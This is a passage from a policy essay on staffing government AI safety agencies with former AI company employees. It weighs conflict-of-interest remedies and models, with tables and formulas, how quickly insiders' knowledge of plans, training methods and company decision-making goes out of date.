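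If that pattern holds for AI, short appointments make it worse, because the last year is half of a 24-month contract. But the comparison is loose, because a commissioner votes on decisions worth a great deal to a company, whereas most of the British institute's staff run tests. If a tester went easy on a model, a colleague could discover it by repeating the test. The risk seems greater at the AI Office, which can impose fines.

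The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, in which former officials can't work for companies they oversaw. Von Knebel suggests at least two years, while acknowledging that such rules put off good candidates. For the engineers on the British list, a two-year ban would last as long as the job. They would take a pay cut to join the government and then be barred from the best-paying employers in the field, so many would presumably turn the job down. Britain applies its ordinary conflict-of-interest policy to the institute's staff, along with the business appointment rules that cover anyone leaving the civil service.

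Recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions about a former employer, works well when there are hundreds of companies to regulate but badly for frontier AI. If Burns had recused himself from everything about OpenAI and Anthropic, he would have had little to do with two of the three or four companies that mattered most to his agency.

Hiring academics doesn't remove the problem. Summerfield began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, and many professors of machine learning have had grants, students or consulting work from the industry. Von Knebel describes a subtler kind of capture, in which regulators identify with people in the industry, defer to their status or befriend them and become loyal. That could affect anyone who spends enough time with AI researchers to learn the field, including an official who follows Collins's advice to learn by talking to them.

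The clearest British controversy involved a move from government to an AI company. Matt Clifford helped set up the taskforce, advised the Prime Minister on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he accepted a job at Anthropic that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a "global lobbying role", and planned to keep the ARIA chair. The government at first thought it was enough for him to stay out of relevant decisions. The committee objected, and within days he gave up the chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stresses that nobody had alleged any impropriety.

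Clifford would have been valuable to Anthropic because he knew how the British government makes decisions about AI. Governments want similar inside knowledge of AI companies from lab alumni. Officials who worry about the revolving door should perhaps worry more about people moving from government to companies, because a company can use a former adviser's knowledge in its next meeting with ministers, whereas former company employees mostly can't tell a government what they know.

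### Permanent hires, short tours, secondments and panels

How long people stay affects how fresh their knowledge is. Suppose an agency fills $N$ posts with people straight from AI companies, each stays for $T$ years, and their start dates are evenly spread. At any moment the average time since they left a company is $T/2$, and the agency has to find $N/T$ new people every year. For 100 posts that gives:

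| Length of stay | Average time since leaving a company | New hires needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 200 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 50 |
| 10 years | 5 years | 10 |

The six-month tours in the first row are not feasible for a whole institute. Only a few thousand people have trained or tested frontier models, and an agency that replaced its entire staff twice a year would spend most of its time training new arrivals. Two-year tours are barely feasible at Britain's scale, especially since many of the posts don't need AI company alumni. How much an average gap of one year matters depends on how quickly the knowledge goes out of date.

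Permanent staff keep the most knowledge in the institution. They can train newcomers, remember why a test changed, and notice when a company's answer differs from the one it gave three years ago. Their knowledge of the companies becomes outdated, though testers keep their evaluation skills current by working on new models.

The British government has used two-year appointments as a compromise to bring people in. They can start within weeks, but would presumably have to win an open competition to stay longer. DSIT's *Response* to a question about these appointments explains that they are for skills the civil service currently lacks. If everyone left after 24 months, the civil service would still lack those skills, unless the people who left had trained others or, as with Inspect, put some of what they knew into software.

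Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a few months, bring in more current knowledge than any other full-time arrangement. Britain's competition authority took 12 lawyers from law firms this way in 2025, for five to eight months each. Such firms presumably also advise companies that the authority investigates, so the government already accepts this sort of conflict where it thinks it can manage it. An engineer on loan from Anthropic would be a harder case, because they would still have a job to return to, be even less free than a former employee to discuss unreleased models, and see how the government tests their employer's rivals. The taskforce's known secondees were safer choices because they came from a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Von Knebel warns more generally that a regulator that borrows expertise without building its own can become more dependent on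 outsiders.

Advisory panels are cheap and quick to set up, and their members stay in their jobs, so their knowledge stays current. But the members with the most current inside knowledge work for the companies, and they have the strongest interest in what the panel advises. The EU's expert group on AI ethics, which reported in 2019, had 52 members, of whom only four were ethicists. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and the group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Panels also meet too rarely to help with a confusing test result when it comes in, so they are better suited to questions that come up once or twice a year, such as which risks to test for next.

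Leung has now moved from the first kind of role to something like the last. She remains the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government, and also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Her experience of OpenAI dates from 2023, and she has since spent three years testing every major company's models and advising a prime minister. Her advice will probably draw much more on those three years than on what she learned at OpenAI.

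## Measurements: how quickly insider knowledge goes out of date

Some measurements, such as how soon other developers match a new model and how fast training methods improve, put rough limits on how long some inside knowledge lasts. No study has tested this directly by listing what a former employee of an AI company knew, such as what Leung knew about OpenAI in 2023, and checking a year later how much of it was still secret or still true.

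### Four secrets with dates

The most direct evidence is a handful of facts that insiders knew early and outsiders learned later. Shlegeris, who valued a company job at 2.5 months of foresight, based that guess partly on cases like these:

| Case | What insiders knew | When outsiders learned it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | How to balance model size and data | March 2022 | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | What the pretrained model could do | March 2023 | About 7 months |
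| o1 | That a new kind of reasoning model worked | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos | How the model scored on tests | Spring 2026 | About 1 month |

The Chinchilla result, named after a Google DeepMind model, concerns how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. Developers had been building models that were too big for the amount of text they used. DeepMind found that the two should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting $D = 20N$ into the rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives

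$$N \approx \sqrt{C/120}$$

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. By this formula, it should have used the same compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the new balance between parameters and tokens made training 3.7 times as efficient, so a developer who knew about it needed less than a third of the compute to reach the same performance.

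According to Shlegeris, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew this before DeepMind published it, but he doesn't say how long before. The gap was probably no more than about two years, because OpenAI's January 2020 paper still recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. Staff who knew could have explained it to an official in one sentence.

With o1, the method stayed secret for longer than the model's abilities did. It existed inside OpenAI, under the name Q*, by November 2023. When o1 came out ten months later, users could see that the model did better by reasoning at length, but OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained the model to do so. The Chinese company DeepSeek then published a working method with its R1 model, which came out 130 days after the first version of o1. Someone who left OpenAI in November 2023 knowing how the method worked would therefore have had a secret for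 about 14 months. (Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew it, so insiders may be poor judges of which facts are secret.)

These delays are probably shorter than average, because the table leaves out secrets that haven't come out yet. Failed experiments may stay secret the longest. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains. Companies rarely announce such disappointments, so the table has no date for this one.

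### How far behind open models are

It is easier to measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed ones. An outside developer that builds an equally good model has either learned the leading developers' methods or managed without them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model is behind by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

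The 93-day lag depends partly on when open models are released, not only on how quickly Moonshot learns. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. Other measurements, including those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, range from about three months to seven:

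| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | About 3 months |

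The choice of test can greatly change the estimated lag of open models, even for a single model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores it as having only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, then 16 months old. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI, the American testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity, the reverse of the usual pattern.

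### Why copying spoils the clock

Open models can catch up through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The stronger model's training method could stay secret for years after an open model matches its scores.

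People disagree about how much of the catching up comes from distillation. She Zongming (2026), in *Chinese Models Went Quiet for Two Months*, reports that after American companies tightened their defences against it, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models for a while. Critics concluded that these developers had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement on its predecessor. She Zongming takes this as a counterexample, and it suggests that Moonshot can make progress on its own. But the company could have used outputs that it or others had collected earlier.

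The lag of open models can also make knowledge seem to spread more slowly than it does. Open developers usually have less compute, so they may understand a method for months before they have enough compute to use it at scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. If that is right, much of the lag reflects differences in compute rather than knowledge.

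Raschka starts counting when a company releases a model, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For o1, the private period before release was more than twice as long as the public period after it.

So an official can't use the lag to estimate how long a former employee's knowledge of training will stay secret. The lag is a better guide to how long an ability stays exclusive. Someone who wants to know when criminals will be able to run a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, without a company monitoring its use, needs this number regardless of who copied whom.

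### How fast training methods improve

Inside knowledge of training can also go out of date while it is still secret, because the company has moved on. The usual way to measure this is by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If that falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a training recipe that was the best available when someone left will need twice as much compute as the newest one after

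$$\frac{12}{\log_2 g}\ \text{months}$$

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four studies and puts most weight on the cost of running a model. Mertens and colleagues find a 7.5-fold improvement shared across developers over roughly 20 months, or about 3.4 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers progress from models' scores on many tests. Epoch AI gives a best guess based on the whole literature. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly existing abilities become cheap to reproduce.

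| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until an old recipe needs twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4 times | 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 4 months |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | 2–3 months |

All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year for its own guess, and the pretraining estimates it reviews range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies publish little about training compute, and the published estimates mostly leave out improvements in post-training, where much of the recent progress has been. Still, even by the slowest estimate in the table, a recipe falls behind by a factor of two within nine months.

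An official doesn't necessarily lose half the benefit of knowing the recipe in nine months, because progress seems to come from a few large steps and many small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla balance. (The researchers ran small experiments and extrapolated to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute, so the exact share could be far off.) Both steps have been public for years. A former employee's list of this spring's small improvements will soon be outdated, but few officials would have any use for it anyway, except to learn whether it includes an advance as important as Chinchilla.

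Insider knowledge about training data may last longest. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress, and Shlegeris notes that even open-weight developers keep their data mixes secret. Someone who downloads a model can inspect its architecture but can't see what data its developer trained it on.

Mertens and colleagues come closest to measuring a company's own know-how. Across 809 models, differences between companies explain 14–18% of the variation in performance, and some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small ones do. But even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. An engineer who worked on one of a company's models may therefore not know why another did better.

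The study can't show how fast a company's advantage fades, because it treats the advantage as fixed from late 2022 to March 2025. It had too few models from each company to let the advantage vary over time. It also leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside guesses about the size of some closed models. With more recent data and enough models per company, the same method could directly estimate how fast the advantage fades.

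### What companies pay to protect

Some companies pay departing staff to stay away from rivals, and the length of that period gives a rough idea of how long they think inside knowledge matters. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British researchers to non-compete terms of six months, or a year for some senior people. Some spent that time on garden leave, during which they were paid but did not work.

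The length of the leave reveals less than it seems to. Suppose a departing researcher's knowledge would be worth $v$ a month to a rival at first, halves in value every $h$ months, and costs the company a salary of $s$ a month to keep out of the rival's hands. The company should keep paying for

$$t = h \log_2 (v/s)$$

months. A year of leave makes sense if the knowledge starts out worth 16 times the salary and has a half-life of three months. It makes equal sense if the knowledge starts out worth only twice the salary and has a half-life of a year. Garden leave also deprives a rival of a good researcher, which the company might pay for even if the researcher knew no secrets. And courts only enforce terms they consider reasonable, so a company that wanted three years couldn't get them.

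In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the law makes almost all non-compete terms void, so an engineer can leave one company and immediately join a competitor, taking along the skills they learned. The companies rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law instead. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok model and planned to join OpenAI. Such suits don't show how quickly insider knowledge goes out of date either, because a court mainly has to decide whether the information was secret and whether somebody took it improperly. It is also much easier to prove that someone copied a file than that they remembered what was in it.

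Secrets can get out without anyone changing jobs. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

Garden leave can delay government hiring too. A ministry doesn't compete with Google, so a plain non-compete shouldn't stop a Google researcher from joining the ministry. But a researcher on garden leave is still an employee and normally can't start another job until the leave ends.

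### A simple model

Since none of these measurements gives a half-life, a calculation has to assume some. Let each part of someone's knowledge keep

$$2^{-t/h}$$

of its value $t$ months after they leave, where $h$ is its half-life. A single secret doesn't fade like this, because GPT-4's abilities were secret until the day OpenAI announced them and public from then on. But if a person knows many secrets, and each has the same chance of coming out in any given month, the share still secret should follow this curve. A half-life of three months means that about 21% of the remaining secrets come out each month. With a half-life of 36 months, it is about 2%.

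An illustrative model gives plans and unreleased results a half-life of three months, training methods 12 months, and evaluation skill and knowledge of how the company decides 36 months. The dated cases slightly support the three-month figure. Secrets about what GPT-4, o1 and Mythos could do lasted about seven, ten and one months respectively, an average of six. In this model, the half-life is 0.69 times the average lifetime, or about four months. The true figure may be longer because the average excludes secrets that never came out.

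How much up-to-date insider knowledge an employer gets from a new hire depends on how soon the person starts. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire someone within weeks. American federal hiring has taken about 100 days on average in recent years, and a top-secret clearance can add six months or more, so a nine-month wait is plausible for a federal job that requires one.

| Time since leaving the company | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 12 months | Half-life of 36 months |
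|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a fast British hire starts) | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 9 months (an American hire with clearance starts) | 13% | 59% | 84% |
| 12 months | 6% | 50% | 79% |
| 21 months (a year's garden leave, then nine months' wait) | 1% | 30% | 67% |
| 33 months (a two-year post ends after a nine-month wait) | under 0.1% | 15% | 53% |

On these assumptions, if a government takes nine months to hire someone, seven-eighths of what they knew about plans and unreleased results will be out of date before they start, but only a sixth of their longest-lasting knowledge will be. Faster hiring therefore matters a lot if an agency wants to know what is coming next, but not very much if it wants an experienced judge of safety tests.

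A person's knowledge as a whole has no single half-life. If the three kinds are equally valuable at the start, half the total value is gone after about ten months. Losing half of what remains takes another 20, because by then the short-lived knowledge has nearly all gone. The rate of loss also depends on the person's job. For an official who plans for new capabilities, plans and results might make up 70% of the starting value, methods 20% and the rest 10%, in which case 22% of the value would remain after a year. For an official who supervises a company, the shares might be 10%, 30% and 60%, and 63% would remain.

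A company's staff could measure the half-lives directly with fairly little effort. They could write a sealed list of what they believed outsiders didn't know, then open it a year later to see which items had become public and which were no longer true. Unlike the dated cases, this would count information that had stayed secret. METR's six staff inside Anthropic might be able to do this without revealing anything confidential, since they would only have to publish the percentages.

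### What lasts and what contacts can renew

Knowledge of a company's plans goes out of date fastest, but a former employee's knowledge that the company dropped a method because it failed can remain useful until somebody makes the method work. This could save a regulator from worrying about the wrong thing for years.

Thirty-six months is probably too long for a tester who no longer runs tests, because their knowledge of which company's test software breaks, and how, may be out of date within one or two model generations.

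Knowledge of how a company decides may also have a shorter half-life than the table assumes, because the companies are growing so fast. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. Even if nobody quit, a year after someone left

$$1 - \frac{1}{2.3} \approx 57\%$$

of the staff would be people who had joined since, and after two years it would be 81%. The chief executive may well be the same person, and so may the few others who can stop a release. But a former employee who says "the safety team would never accept that" could be describing a team that has mostly changed.

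In the model, the value of knowledge can't fall below zero, but outdated knowledge can do harm. Suppose someone left OpenAI in the summer of 2023 and told a minister in late 2024 that progress depended on ever larger pretraining runs. A graduate student who had read about o1 would have given the minister better advice.

Former employees can replace some of the knowledge they lose by talking to current employees, as Shlegeris does from outside. These conversations are good for keeping up with which problems insiders are worrying about and what they consider normal. The conversations are least reliable for knowledge of plans and unreleased results, which companies guard most closely and former employees most need to replace.

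A former employee also needs to keep making new contacts, because at 2.3-fold growth their friends make up a smaller share of the company each year even if they all stay. An official who keeps meeting new staff through work, as Leung could at the AI Security Institute, is better placed than one who relies on old colleagues.

### Is the insiders' lead growing?

The frontier's lead over open models doesn't seem to have lengthened on public measures. Open models were about three months behind in both October 2025 and December 2026, though the two figures come from different indices. But frontier models now improve more in three months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its general ability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. At those rates, a three-month lead has grown from 1.5 points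 to 3.5.

Competition should shorten the time that knowledge stays private, and some recent delays are short. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October, and the American government's voluntary framework asks for a delay of at most 30 days. Delays like these give employees a small advantage, far smaller than the one OpenAI's employees had from the company's long silence about Q*.

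Strong models that companies don't release at all, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are a bigger problem. Even when companies do release a product, outsiders learn less about the underlying model from a finished application, such as a research assistant or a coding agent, than they would from direct access, as Shlegeris points out.

Faster research could widen the lead further. Tadepalli has tried to work out whether AI research could accelerate without extra chips or human staff. This would require AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and to become efficient enough that the same chips could run many more automated researchers. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't a probability, since the inputs are very uncertain. The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations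 in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Company staff are likely to have much better data on this than anyone outside, so they may already have a considerable advantage on one of the largest questions in AI policy.

Current employees' lead has therefore probably grown since the spring of 2026, mostly because of unreleased models. This growth couldn't show up in the open-weight lag, which only counts publicly available models.

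Former employees may not benefit from faster research or greater secrecy. If research goes twice as fast, each half-life in the simple model is cut in half. After a year, 0.4% of the shortest-lived knowledge would remain instead of 6%, and 25% of what people knew about training methods instead of 50%. Greater secrecy would have the opposite effect, because what former employees know would take longer to become public. But a fact can stay secret long after it stops being true of the company's current models, and former employees would have no way of knowing which of their facts were out of date.
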